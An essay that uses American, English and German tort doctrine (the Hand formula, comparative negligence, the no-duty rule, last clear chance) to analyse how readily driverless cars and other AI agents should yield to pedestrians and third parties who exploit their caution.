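# How Far AI Agents Should Yield: Lessons from the Law of Fault and Right of Way

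## The problem with always giving way, and the legal terms needed

An AI agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. Examples include driverless cars and purchasing assistants that shop and haggle for a customer. Agents often meet people or other agents who want something to which the principal has a legitimate claim, such as the next gap in traffic or a refund that a contract promises. The agent can act on the claim, or it can yield, which means giving up the claim in that encounter so that the other party goes first or has its way. An agent's assertiveness is how readily it acts on a contested claim. Engineers have only recently had to choose how assertive a machine should be, but lawyers have argued about a similar question for two centuries. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, has to decide what a person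 with priority on the road owes to someone who ignores that priority.

A driverless car approaches a crossing on a green light while a pedestrian waits at the curb, facing a red signal. She sees that the car is driverless and steps out because she expects it to brake. She would have waited for a human driver, who might be looking at a phone. The car brakes, she crosses, and the passenger loses four seconds.

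In *Automatorts*, an economic analysis of accident law for driverless cars, the law professor Eric Talley (2019) considers a similar pedestrian. He asks whether she may count on the software to adapt to her, given that it might fail, and whether a court should expect more care from her because she knew the car was driverless. In his model, the most efficient standard of care for someone who can spot a driverless car may be higher or lower than the ordinary one, depending on the situation.

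The car can err here by holding its speed or by giving way too often. If it holds its speed to defend a four-second claim, it may kill someone, and four seconds aren't worth that risk. Braking seems to do little harm by comparison. But this car will meet thousands of pedestrians, and so will every other car that runs the same software. If they all brake for everyone, their passengers can use a green light only when pedestrians let them. A pedestrian who realizes this and acts on it is an exploiter, someone who breaks a rule because they expect the other party to give way. (The planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball has modeled the standoff as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield and both lose heavily if neither does.) How many people would exploit the cars this way is an empirical question. The second error is awkward for the law because it injures no one. Nobody sues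 over four seconds, so if a car always yields in time, no court gets the chance to rule that the pedestrian was wrong.

The concern here is how an agent deals with third parties, not whether it obeys the people in charge of it. If the car's operator sends a command to pull over, the car should pull over, because the operator has authority over it. The pedestrian has no such authority. She is a third party with a competing interest, and her stepping out is not an instruction. Obeying an operator and giving way to a third party can both look docile, but an agent can do the first without the second. A purchasing assistant, for example, can stop the moment its owner tells it to and still refuse to pay a seller's fee that the contract does not allow.

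### What a green light gives

Under section 21451 of the California Vehicle Code, a driver with a green light may go, but must yield to pedestrians "lawfully within the intersection or an adjacent crosswalk." Iowa has nearly the same rule. The pedestrian in the example entered against her signal, so she is not there lawfully, this duty to yield does not extend to her, and the car has priority. If the signals were reversed and she had a WALK signal, she would have priority, but under section 21456 of the same code she would still have to let vehicles already lawfully in the intersection clear it.

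Right of way is a legal priority to go first, created by the other party's duty to yield. According to the *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* in Britain's Highway Code, the rules do not give anyone the right of way "in any circumstance." The rules specify when to give way, and drivers should always do so if it can help to avoid an incident. According to *No One Has the Right-of-Way in Florida*, by the law firm Turnpike Law, Florida similarly teaches drivers that state law determines who must yield but gives no one the right of way.

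The pedestrian did wrong by breaking her duty, but that does not mean the car may hit her. In *Butterfield v. Forrester*, decided by the court of King's Bench in 1809, the English chief justice, Lord Ellenborough, remarked that if some people ride on the wrong side of the road, that "would not authorize another purposely to ride ..." The holder of a right of way also does not have to use it. On *3PointTurn*, a podcast from Florida's highway safety department, FLHSMV, listeners learn that a driver whose turn it is may wave the other one on.

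This arrangement works tolerably well for human drivers, partly because they follow the Highway Code's advice imperfectly. Pedestrians know that drivers get impatient or distracted, so they mostly wait. A machine that always followed the advice would be easy to exploit, because people could count on it to give way.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Suppose the car does hit her. Whether she can recover damages from the people responsible for the car depends first on negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. Talley notes that American states overwhelmingly judge drivers by this standard, though how it applies to the maker of a driverless car is harder to settle. A driver who omits a reasonable precaution and so causes harm must pay for it. The victim recovers nothing if the only precaution that would have prevented the accident was unreasonably burdensome.

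Lawyers usually spell out "reasonable" with a formula that Judge Learned Hand wrote for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). Call the burden of a precaution B, the probability of the accident without it P, and the loss if the accident happens L. Reasonable care requires the precaution when

B < P × L.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 injury, for instance, is an expected loss of $100. Schwartz (1978), in *Contributory and Comparative Negligence*, used a risk of that size to explain the test's moral content. Someone who could remove the risk for $60 but doesn't is negligent, while someone who would have to spend $130 may leave it alone. On this reading, the law requires people to give the welfare of others the same weight as their own, and no more. This is a partial argument against the idea that a careful agent must always give way.

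The argument that yielding encourages people to step out gives the car at the crossing little reason not to brake, though. Suppose braking costs one dollar, counting the passenger's time and the slight risk of being hit from behind. If the expected loss from not braking is $100, the car must brake. If the pedestrian is already in front of the bumper, P is close to one and the expected loss is close to $100,000. The harm from encouraging other people to step out could be added to B, but on these invented figures it would have to reach $99 per encounter in the first case and nearly $100,000 in the second to justify not braking. The second figure is hard to believe. The argument is more promising for a policy that the car's maker sets in advance, before any particular person is in the road, because P is then small in each encounter and the effects on pedestrians' habits add up over all of them.

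*Carroll Towing* is the source of the best-known formula for negligence, but its facts bear on yielding at least as much as the formula does, because the victim had failed to guard against other people's carelessness. A tug's deckhand and a harbormaster badly readjusted the lines of some barges on the Manhattan waterfront. Six barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody was on board to notice the leak, so she sank with her cargo of flour. The Second Circuit let her owner recover in full for the collision damage but left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand reasoned that in a crowded wartime harbor it was "not beyond reasonable expectation" that hurried people would do careless work, so the owner should have kept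 someone aboard during working hours.

Juries do not multiply probabilities in practice. Using the standard citation index, Schwartz found that no state court had ever cited *Carroll Towing*. Its test reached the courts through the Restatement, an influential summary of tort law.

### When both sides were careless

The pedestrian was careless too, at least about her own safety, and under the older law that could prevent her from recovering any damages. In *Butterfield*, a man repairing his house had put a pole across part of the road. Another man, riding as fast as his horse could go, hit it and was badly hurt, though there was enough light to see the pole from a hundred yards away. He recovered nothing, because he could have avoided the accident with ordinary care, and the other man's fault did not excuse him from taking it.

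Lawyers trace the rule of contributory negligence to this case. Under that rule, a victim who was also careless recovers nothing. The main exception was the doctrine of last clear chance, which let a careless victim recover from a party who had the final opportunity to avoid the harm. Almost everywhere in the United States, contributory negligence has been replaced by comparative negligence, which divides the loss according to each party's share of fault. Pure comparative negligence applies this division whatever the shares are, while the modified form gives nothing to victims whose share is too large. Some states bar victims whose share is 50 percent or more, and others bar only those who were more at fault than the other side, which lawyers call a 51 percent bar.

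A victim who loses $100,000 and is 40 percent at fault recovers nothing from a negligent defendant under contributory negligence. She recovers $60,000 under pure comparative negligence or either modified rule. The comparative rules give different results only when her share of the fault reaches 50 percent.

| Victim's share of fault | Contributory negligence | Pure comparative | Modified, 50 percent bar | Modified, 51 percent bar |
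|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 50 percent | $0 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 60 percent | $0 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |

The lower rows matter for an exploiter because a jury could well assign her more than half of the fault for stepping out in front of a car on purpose. In an ordinary negligence claim, fault is divided only if the defendant was negligent. If the car braked as promptly as reasonable care required and still hit her, she gets nothing under any of these rules.

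The Supreme Court of California argued most fully for the change in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975), which was itself a dispute about priority. Nga Li turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic in Los Angeles to reach a service station, although a taxi was too close for the turn to be safe. The taxi driver should have been able to rely on her to wait, but he had come through the intersection on a yellow light at about 30 miles per hour, which the trial judge found unsafe there, and he hit the back of her car. Because both were negligent, she could recover no damages under the old rule.

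The higher court replaced that rule with pure comparative negligence. It reasoned that if liability rests on fault, the extent of fault should determine the extent of liability. Juries were already reducing damages in such cases instead of denying them, but they did so inconsistently and not openly. The court also rejected the modified form because it only moves the arbitrary cutoff. Under that form, a victim with 49 percent of the fault recovers 51 percent of her loss, while one with 50 percent may recover nothing.

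Once the shift began, it spread quickly across the country. In 1968 all but seven states still kept the traditional defense, by Schwartz's account, but comparative negligence became the majority rule during 1974, and at least 32 states had it by late 1976. Some supporters had less principled motives than the California court. Many car insurers had opposed the change for years but came to support it, hoping to head off no-fault insurance plans that threatened the whole liability system.

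Most states did not adopt the pure rule as California did, and some that had it have recently abandoned it. A chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), updated in June 2026, lists ten states under the pure rule, 35 under a modified rule, and South Dakota under its own variant. Florida dropped the pure rule for most negligence suits in 2023. Louisiana's legislature did the same with *House Bill No. 431* (2025), which took effect at the start of 2026. New York still counts among the ten, but since May 26, 2026 it has barred claimants in car injury cases who were more at fault than the defendants. Before that, as Ferstendig (2026) explains in *New York State Law Digest*, a plaintiff with 95 percent of the fault could still collect 5 percent of the damages.

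Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia never made the change, and the District of Columbia still follows the old rule for most purposes. Under that rule, a jaywalker hit by a car recovers nothing, as Bloomberg Law notes in *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*. The District made an exception in 2016. Under the D.C. Code's *Contributory negligence limitation*, a pedestrian in a collision with a motor vehicle keeps her claim unless her negligence was greater than that of all the defendants together. A pedestrian who is 40 percent at fault when a negligent driver hits her in Washington can therefore still recover. In Virginia she would get nothing unless an exception such as last clear chance applied.

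## The case for relying on others to obey the rules

Every rule for dividing a loss depends on who was negligent. A driver who obeys the signals may still be negligent if the law expects him to allow for people who don't. But many American courts have said that a careful person need not guard against the negligence of others, a position known as the no-duty rule. Barnes and McCool (1994), in *Reasonable Care in Tort Law*, quote more than a dozen of these courts, but only to attack the rule, because they think its exceptions leave little of it in force.

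Several of the cases are collisions at intersections. In *Elam v. Ethical Prescription Pharmacy* (1980), a driver ran a stop sign and collided with one who had priority. The District of Columbia's highest court said the driver with priority could assume that traffic from the side street would stop. In the Texas case *Henderson v. Morris* (1971), the other driver stopped but then pulled out without yielding, and the court again saw no duty to anticipate unlawful conduct. The case closest to the car at the crossing is *Williams v. Sossman's Funeral Home* (1958), in which an ambulance in North Carolina went through a red light and hit a driver who had entered on green. The court held that the driver had to stay alert and heed whatever a prudent driver would see, but was "not required to anticipate negligence on the part of other drivers."

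People have a duty to stay alert because some dangers would exist even if everyone behaved well. In *Dempsey v. Horton* (1935), a pedestrian stood in the middle of a street for several minutes without looking for traffic. The Missouri Supreme Court reasoned that even careful drivers endanger someone who does that, so he could not excuse himself by presuming that drivers would be careful. Similarly, a driver with a green light still has to watch for a pedestrian who entered lawfully and is finishing her crossing.

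In *Henderson* and *Williams*, the person who relied on the rule was the plaintiff, seeking compensation from a rule-breaker. In the driverless car's case, the rule would be a defense after the car hit a rule-breaker. Some courts have also stated the rule in cases where the defendant hit a rule-breaker. In *Kubasinski v. Johnson* (1973), a Michigan driver trying to pass another vehicle hit a cyclist who was not keeping to the right as the law required. The court called it "almost axiomatic" that nobody need anticipate another person's negligent or unlawful act.

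### Flax beside a railway

The U.S. Supreme Court defended the principle more fully in *LeRoy Fibre Co. v. Chicago, M. & St.P. Ry* (1914), a case about a fire beside a railway. A company in Grand Meadow, Minnesota, made tow, a coarse fiber, from flax straw. It had set up some years after the railway and kept about 230 stacks of straw, each weighing three tons or more, on its own land beside the line. The nearer row stood 70 to 75 feet from the center of the track and the farther row about 85 feet. On a windy day in April 1907, a stack in the farther row caught fire just after a locomotive passed, and all the straw burned. The jury found that the engineer had carelessly let sparks escape, but also that a prudent owner would not have kept flax within 100 feet of the track. Because the company was negligent too, it recovered nothing at trial.

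An appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether the jury should have considered the company's carelessness. Justice McKenna, writing for the majority, answered that it should not. The company had to guard against the dangers of a carefully run railway, but not those of a careless one. He wrote that an owner's rights in the use of his land "cannot be limited by the wrongs of another." He also asked where such a limit would stop. Houses and crops burn too, so if flax has to be kept back from the track, it is hard to see why they should not be. Under the opposite rule, a railway could in effect take land from its neighbors by running its engines badly, and it would take more land the worse it ran them.

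Justice Holmes wrote separately, with the chief justice's agreement. He accepted for the sake of argument that people may generally assume their neighbors will not be negligent. But he thought an owner should bear the loss if he stacked flax so close to the track that even a well-managed train would probably set it alight. This would apply even if the engine that burned it was badly run, because Holmes considered the difference between a negligent spark and an unavoidable one too fine to decide such a case. He would have let a jury decide whether 70 feet was too near by that test, though he thought five feet was plainly too near and half a mile plainly far enough. But he too measured the owner's duty against a prudently managed train, so the railway would still have to pay if a careless engine burned flax that was safe from careful ones.

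A right of way can shrink as McKenna feared. Suppose a car passes 200 people a day who are waiting at a red signal, and has to slow down for each of them in case they step out. If each slowdown takes four seconds, the car loses more than 13 minutes a day, even if nobody steps out that day. The people who sometimes do step out have taken that time from its passengers, much as careless engineers would have taken the strip of land.

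The comparison fails on an important point, however, because the flax company risked only its own straw when it relied on the railway to be careful. A car that relies on pedestrians to obey the rules risks their lives, and the person who gets hurt may be the one who broke the rule. McKenna did not have to decide whether someone may injure a wrongdoer while exercising a right. His reasoning supports compensating a careful party who is harmed much more clearly than it supports immunity for a careful party who causes harm.

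### The economic argument

Economists arrived at the no-duty rule through a different argument. Barnes and McCool recount a problem that Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal judge, posed in a 1977 edition of his textbook. An accident will cost the victim $1,000. She could prevent it for $100, and the injurer could prevent it for $50. Only one precaution is necessary, so the injurer ought to act because he is the cheapest avoider, the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

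If a court applies the Hand formula to the injurer and the victim separately, both are negligent, since $50 and $100 are both less than $1,000. Under contributory negligence, the victim recovers nothing. Expecting this, the injurer has no reason to spend his $50, so the victim has to spend $100 to protect herself. The accident is prevented, but it costs $100 when it should have cost $50.

Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, had already worked out a standard that avoids this result. The court judges each party on the assumption that the other is taking optimal care, meaning the care that minimizes the total cost of accidents and precautions. Posner adopted the same idea in his 1986 edition. If the injurer spends his $50, the victim's optimal spending is zero, so she is not negligent if she spends nothing. The injurer would therefore have to pay the full $1,000 after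 an accident, and he spends the $50 to avoid that.

Comparative negligence doesn't remove the problem if courts still judge each party separately. Suppose a jury would put 40 percent of the fault on the victim and 60 percent on the injurer. Each would rather take the precaution than bear a share of the loss, but would most like the other to take it. The law would then have created a version of the game of chicken.

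| How the court judges care | Victim bears if neither acts | Injurer bears if neither acts | What the parties have reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each separately, contributory negligence | $1,000 | $0 | Victim spends $100 |
| Each separately, comparative negligence (40/60) | $400 | $600 | Each waits for the other to act |
| Each may assume the other is careful | $0 | $1,000 | Injurer spends $50 |

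The argument also holds when the victim can prevent the accident more cheaply than the injurer. If she could prevent it for $50 and he could for $100, he would not be negligent, so she would bear her own loss and have good reason to spend the $50.

Sometimes the cheapest way to prevent an accident requires both parties to take precautions. In *Levi v. Southwest Louisiana Electric Membership Cooperative* (1989), a worker raised the mast of his oil-drilling truck into an uninsulated power line carrying 14,400 volts and was permanently disabled. The company could have raised the line, or the worker could have moved the truck somewhere safer before every repair. The court suggested that it might have been cheaper than either for the company to put a warning sign on the pole and hang an orange ball from the wire, and for the worker to use the ball as a guide while raising the mast. On Posner's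 account, each party takes its precaution because it may assume that the other will. A worker who had to plan for a negligent company might keep moving his truck even where a marked wire would have let him work safely.

As a judge, Posner stated the principle in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987). An intruder attacked a hotel guest after forcing open a sliding door that she had chained but not locked. She sued, and Posner upheld the verdict for the hotel. Due care, he wrote, is the care that is best if the potential victim is also reasonably careful, and nobody can "by his carelessness raise the standard of care of those he encounters." That statement is much broader than the case required. According to the summary in H2O, an open library of legal casebooks, the guest had not proved that the hotel could have taken any cost-effective precaution. The legal scholar Brenner Johnson (2020), in *McCarty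 v. Pheasant Run, Inc*, wrote an imagined dissent that rejects cost-benefit tests in cases of sexual violence, where courts often undervalue what the victim loses.

Posner applied the principle to machinery in *Pomer v. Schoolman* (1989), a closer parallel to the crossing. A truck driver on his first day at a farm got out to watch his truck being loaded, stood next to the running corn head of a combine and fell into it. A jury cleared the combine's operator of negligence. The appeals court agreed, and Posner reasoned that an operator need not guard against accidents that people can avoid with elementary care.

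Some of the case law that economists rely on does not fit their version of the test. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand expected the barge owner to allow for other people's hurried work. The economists Feldman and Kim (2002) found that Hand's rule in that opinion differs from the one modern theorists usually apply under his name.

Brown's result also depends on courts knowing what every precaution costs and how well it works. If the pedestrian would have to wait 30 seconds for her signal and the car would lose only four by braking, the car can avoid the collision at lower cost in that encounter, at least if her time is worth as much as the passenger's. A court that repeated this calculation for every encounter might therefore give her the priority that the signal gave the car. The better economic defense of the right of way is that the signal settles priority in advance for everyone who uses the crossing,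 so no one has to compare costs in each encounter.

Claeys (2015), in *Sparks Cases in Contemporary Law and Economic Scholarship*, makes a similar point about railway fires. He contrasts the usual economic approach with that of the Austrian school, whose members doubt that judges can learn enough to identify the most valuable use of contested land. They prefer simple, clear property boundaries, with railways strictly liable (whether or not they were careless) for fires their sparks start on other people's land. A traffic signal also sets a clear boundary, though it divides time instead of land.

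The larger weakness is that Brown's argument covers only people who respond to the law. In Posner's example, the injurer spends his $50, so the victim's $100 precaution is never worth taking. But some people are careless no matter what the legal consequences are. When the victim can see that the injurer has not acted, she must choose between spending $100 and suffering a $1,000 loss, and it is hard to call doing nothing efficient. The economists can reply that it is worth accepting an occasional avoidable accident to preserve the right person's incentive to take care. Whether they are right depends on how many people would stop taking care if others covered for them.

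### Why the careful should not have to make room

Even without Brown's model, many people would find it unfair for a careful driver to pay because someone else was careless. Barnes and McCool, who want to abolish the no-duty rule, grant that it has this appeal. They compare the duty to allow for others' negligence to cleaning up litter that someone else dropped. In *Dunn v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad* (1989), the Illinois Supreme Court made the related argument that everyone already has to use ordinary care, and a general duty to guard against other people's failures would add an intolerable burden. The same court had applied the idea strictly in 1985, when it held that car occupants had no duty to wear seat belts to guard against another driver's negligence. Many other states reduce damages for injuries that a seat belt would have prevented.

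The *Dunn* argument is weaker for machines in one respect. Much of the burden on a human driver is attention, because nobody can watch every side street all day. A driverless car monitors all directions anyway, so detecting a rule-breaker adds little burden. But giving way to her still delays the passenger as much as it would delay a human driver.

Some theorists think fairness is the real basis of negligence law. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, argues that people commonly prefer a result that respects each person's equal freedom and dignity to one that maximizes total satisfaction. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, proposes a more specific principle, that everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security from risk. Two planes flying in the same area endanger each other about equally, which Fletcher calls reciprocal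 risk, so neither pilot owes the other compensation unless he flies or maintains his plane carelessly. People on the ground don't endanger planes, so the risk to them is nonreciprocal, and a pilot who crashes onto a house must pay even if he was careful.

Ordinary drivers also impose reciprocal risks, and in Fletcher's scheme a driver is negligent when he imposes much more risk on others than they impose on him. The no-duty rule fits this scheme because a driver who keeps to the rules already gives other drivers as much security as he receives. If he also had to make up for their carelessness, they would receive more security than they gave.

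But a car can easily kill a pedestrian, while she can do little to its occupants beyond making it brake or swerve. By Fletcher's measure, the car seems to impose a nonreciprocal risk on her. He does deny recovery to victims who impose excessive risks on the defendant, but a pedestrian who steps out mostly endangers herself. An exploiter takes time from the passengers, and McKenna's argument about shrinking rights describes that loss better than Fletcher's does. Losing time is also a less serious complaint than losing equal security, so it seems a poor reason for hitting a pedestrian.

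### The German principle of trust

German law has a version of the no-duty rule that includes its own limits. Under the *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, or principle of trust, road users who obey the rules may generally rely on others to obey them too. A driver on a priority road need not slow down at every side street in case someone fails to stop. The courts developed the principle because traffic could hardly flow if everyone had to prepare for every possible violation.

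Drivers may rely on others to obey the rules only when that is reasonable in the circumstances. They can no longer do so once there are visible signs that someone is about to break a rule, and they usually can't invoke the principle if they are breaking a relevant rule themselves. The principle also doesn't cover violations so common that a careful driver would expect them. Section 3 of the German road traffic regulations makes further exceptions for children, elderly people and people in need of help. Drivers must exclude any danger to them, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. The courts expect drivers to slow down for a child on a sidewalk when the child's behavior or the surroundings suggest that something may go wrong, but they have not generally required it for every child.

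The exception for common violations limits how far the principle can protect driverless cars from exploiters. The cars may trust pedestrians to wait as long as only a few step out in front of them, but if stepping out becomes a habit, a careful operator has to expect it, and the cars can no longer rely on their priority at the places where people most often ignore it. Enough wrongdoers together could therefore weaken the right of way, which McKenna thought no wrongdoer should be able to do. The German courts accept this because the principle depends on what a sensible driver can believe, and a sensible driver can't believe that people will wait if they usually don't.

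### When the pedestrian is a child or drunk

The no-duty rule is easiest to apply against the exploiter at the crossing, because she understood the signal and could have waited. Making her bear the loss would give her a reason to stay on the curb, as Brown's model requires, and would answer the complaint that she is taking advantage of other people's care.

Suppose instead that a six-year-old runs out after a ball. She isn't counting on the software to brake and has probably not noticed that the car has no driver. No rule about damages will change what she does. Fletcher distinguishes a justified act, which is permissible, from an excused one, which is wrong but for which the person can't fairly be blamed. The child's age only excuses her, so she still should not have crossed against the car's green light. But the fairness argument, that wrongdoers should not profit at the expense of the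 careful, has little force against someone too young to blame.

The economic argument does not protect the car in this case either. Each party may assume that the other is taking optimal care, but optimal care for a six-year-old can't include judgment she doesn't have. A driver who assumes that children are as careful as they can be should still expect some to run into the road. Posner conceded much of this in *Davis v. Consolidated Rail* (1986), a year before *McCarty*. He wrote that some negligence is unavoidable because the law sets its standard by the average person and some people are less able to take care. Injurers may therefore owe some protection to the negligent, especially when negligence is likely or the burden of taking care is very small. Braking for a child who is already in the road is a small burden by almost any standard.

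An adult who is too drunk to read the signal is a harder case. He chose to drink, so it is fair to blame him for being drunk, and a rule that left him with the loss might persuade a few people to take a taxi home. At the curb, though, he is no more responsive to the law than the child is, and he is not exploiting anyone. German law would probably treat him as a person in need of help if he was visibly drunk. Under the broad wording of *McCarty* he would get no extra care, although the concession in *Davis* might still help him.

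The car often cannot tell these people apart. It may recognize a child by her size, but a drunk man and an exploiter can step off the curb in much the same way, and the car has perhaps a second or two to respond. If it held its speed to deter exploiters, it would sometimes kill people who were not trying to exploit it. The arguments for relying on others are much stronger while everyone is still on the sidewalk. The car may then reasonably keep its normal speed on a green light and assume that an adult waiting at the red signal will keep waiting, unless something about her suggests otherwise.

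## The case for a duty on whoever can still prevent the harm

A pedestrian who has stepped in front of a moving car may be unable to save herself, while the driver may still have time to stop. English judges considered a similar case in 1842. The owner of a donkey had tied its forefeet together and turned it loose on a public road about eight yards wide. A wagon and three horses came down a slight slope at what a witness called "a smartish pace," with the driver some distance behind the horses. They ran over the donkey, which died soon afterward.

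According to Whitney's *Davies v. Mann*, a case brief for economics students, the trial judge told the jury to find for the donkey's owner if the driver could have avoided the accident with ordinary care, even if it was illegal to leave the animal there. The jury awarded the owner 40 shillings. The defendant cited *Butterfield* in asking for a new trial, but the Court of Exchequer let the verdict stand. Baron Parke, one of the judges, said that the driver had to travel at a pace likely to prevent harm even if the donkey had no business being there. Otherwise a man could justify driving over goods left in the road, "or even over a man lying asleep there."

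James (1938), in *Last Clear Chance*, argued that the decision applies the same old principle as *Butterfield*, although it looks like a retreat from that case. Under this principle, the loss belongs to the person whose carelessness came last. In *Butterfield*, the pole was already across the road when the careless rider galloped into it, and he recovered nothing. In the later case, the donkey was already on the road when the wagon came down the hill.

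### What a careless victim had to show

American courts called the rule last clear chance. Under it, a careless victim could recover if she was in danger, the defendant knew or should have known it, and he then had time to avoid hitting her by using ordinary care but failed to. A theoretical chance was not enough. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1980) cited an Idaho case in which the danger became apparent only six or seven tenths of a second before the accident, too late for the defendant to have a last clear chance.

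What the defendant had to know depended on whether the victim was helpless or merely inattentive. A helpless victim, such as someone whose foot is stuck in a rail, can no longer escape. Under the Restatement, she could recover even from a defendant who had not seen her, if a proper lookout would have revealed her. An inattentive victim could still step out of danger if she looked up. She could recover only if the defendant had actually seen her and had reason to realize that she wasn't paying attention, as the Arizona Court of Appeals (1979) explained. In one case, the Court of Appeals of Tennessee (1981) had to determine whether a man who died had been helpless, because the people suing over his death would clearly have lost if he had only been inattentive.

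James thought the distinction made little sense if the point was to find the last wrongdoer. He described a deaf man walking toward a streetcar track without looking. The motorman sees him and sounds the gong, but is too slow to realize that the man hasn't heard it. The streetcar needs 40 feet to stop, but the man can stop at the last instant, so his carelessness comes last. Most courts would still have let him recover damages. If the motorman had carelessly failed to see him at all, nearly every court would have denied recovery, although the order of events was the same. James concluded that judges were really comparing how badly each side had behaved, while denying it. He also suspected that most people thought a careless driver of a dangerous vehicle should fare worse than someone who endangered only himself.

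An exploiter at first fits neither the inattentive nor the helpless category, because she is watching the car and can still step back. James noted that courts occasionally compared faults to deny recovery to victims who had seen the defendant coming and then carelessly put themselves in danger. But once an exploiter can no longer get out of the way, she is as helpless as the donkey, and a car that can still stop has the last chance to prevent the accident.

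Comparative negligence removed most of the need for the last clear chance doctrine, which had moved the entire loss from one careless party to the other. A pedestrian who was 60 percent at fault for a $100,000 loss could recover all of it if the driver had the last clear chance, but only $40,000 under pure comparative negligence. Barnes and McCool report that most states abandoned the doctrine once juries could divide losses. A driver who ignores a visible danger is still negligent, but the jury now weighs that failure against the victim's own fault.

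The doctrine lasted longer in Georgia. *The Last Hurrah for Last Clear Chance?* (2018), an article in a journal for Georgia defense lawyers, describes a case in which a vehicle hit a man leaving a liquor store in the dark. The store's owner had refused to sell him wine because he seemed drunk. The state's Court of Appeals ordered a new trial because the jury had heard about last clear chance, though no evidence showed that the driver had seen the man and known he was in danger. A driverless car might well detect such a man in the dark, and its records could show when. Courts would still have to decide whether a computer's detection of a person counts as the knowledge the doctrine requires.

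### How much is left of the no-duty rule

Barnes and McCool see last clear chance as one example of a much wider duty to take corrective precautions, or steps to prevent harm from someone else's negligence. They argue that the exceptions to the no-duty rule "swallow the rule." In many states, judges tell juries that people may assume others will obey the law, but only until they know, or should know, that someone won't. On this reading, a court that finds "no duty" has usually found that the person had no reason to expect the negligence or could do nothing sensible about it.

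Several of the examples come from Illinois, where the courts have stated the no-duty rule firmly. In *Waldron v. Hardwick* (1968), a driver pulled out into a highway lane without signaling or checking her mirror. The plaintiff had the right of way in that lane, but she recovered nothing because she had failed to notice the other car pulling out. The court said a motorist on a preferential street "does not have an absolute right of way" and must look out for vehicles that enter improperly. In *Humbert v. Lowden* (1944), the plaintiff drove onto a railway crossing with the gates up and no bell sounding, and a train came through at 70 miles per hour. The court did not find him at fault, because nothing had warned him.

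In these two cases the question was whether the plaintiffs had looked after themselves. *Star Brewery Co. v. Houck* (1906) is closer to the car at the crossing, because the defendant hit the careless party. A ten-year-old boy playing tag in the street ran into the path of a beer wagon. The driver had seen him, and the Illinois Supreme Court held the brewery liable even though the boy's carelessness had put him there.

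Barnes and McCool also rely on the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Haeg v. Sprague, Warner Co. Inc* (1938), though they get some of it wrong. Edward Haeg was driving a truck toward an intersection in flat country south of Minneapolis on a clear day. A sedan was approaching from his right. He saw it at least four times and thought it was going 50 to 60 miles per hour. He entered the intersection at about 20 miles per hour because, he said, "I expected him to slack up and let me through." The two vehicles collided.

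Barnes and McCool treat Haeg as the driver with priority, but the Minnesota statute gave priority to the sedan unless its driver had lost it by speeding. They also say Haeg's damages were reduced, when the court took away his whole verdict under contributory negligence. Neither mistake weakens their argument much. The court accepted that the sedan's driver had been negligent but still found Haeg's failure to stop "the clearest kind of negligence", whoever had priority. It added that comparative negligence would have been fairer.

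Two judges dissented, and their arithmetic shows how hard it is to say when a driver must stop trusting someone else. Haeg had to travel about 32 more feet to get clear, which would take him 1.1 seconds. By his account, the sedan was 125 feet away, and at 50 miles per hour it would need 1.7 seconds to arrive. On those figures, he would have made it across even if the sedan had not slowed. The majority inferred from the crash that the sedan must have been closer than he said.

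In *Davis v. Consolidated Rail*, Posner applied the Hand formula to several possible precautions against a railway car inspector's carelessness. The inspector, Lonny Davis, crawled under a train in an East St. Louis yard in 1983 without putting up the blue flag that warns crews not to move it. A locomotive had just coupled to the far end, out of his sight, and the crew moved the train without sounding the horn. Davis lost one leg below the knee and most of the other foot. A jury valued his loss at $3 million, put a third of the fault on him, and awarded him $2 million.

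Davis's lawyers argued that someone should have checked under the train before it moved. In *Davis v. Consolidated Rail Corporation*, Posner (1986) rejected this argument because a crew member would have had to look under 50 cars and walk a mile and a half there and back, which might have taken an hour. But he let the verdict stand because sounding the horn would have taken almost no effort. He counted everyone the horn might have saved, including a repairman on top of a car or a brakeman standing between two of them.

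Some of those people would have been careful, so the case supports a duty to the careless less directly than Barnes and McCool suggest. But Posner added that the railroad may have had to sound the horn even if only a careless person was in danger. He wrote that you "cannot close your eyes while driving through an intersection" just because the light is green. His method of adding up the benefits also suits software. The same braking program protects the child, the drunk man, the exploiter and the pedestrian crossing lawfully, so a court should compare the program's cost with the harm it prevents to all of them.

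The economists took their formula from *Carroll Towing*, but it is also their most awkward case, because Hand required the barge owner to guard against another firm's carelessness. He limited that duty to working hours and allowed for a good excuse, so the owner only had to take a fairly cheap precaution against an easily foreseen danger.

These cases weaken the no-duty rule less than "swallow" implies. In *Davis*, Posner quoted an Illinois court as saying that a through highway would lose its purpose if drivers on it had to go slowly enough to stop for everyone who ignored a stop sign. Barnes and McCool could agree, because slowing down at every side road is a burdensome precaution against a rare event. Both rules let the driver keep a normal speed while nothing seems wrong, and the cases Barnes and McCool cite require him to brake once he can see that something is.

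### Four conditions, and a car that sees well

Barnes and McCool set out the conditions under which ignoring another person's negligence is hardest to defend:

1. The negligence is likely.
2. The harm it threatens is severe.
3. A corrective precaution is cheap relative to the risk.
4. The corrective precaution costs little more than the best one, meaning the one the cheapest avoider should have taken.

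In their view, the ideal is for the cheapest avoider to prevent the accident. They call their rule, a duty to correct for others, "second-best" because it applies when he hasn't.

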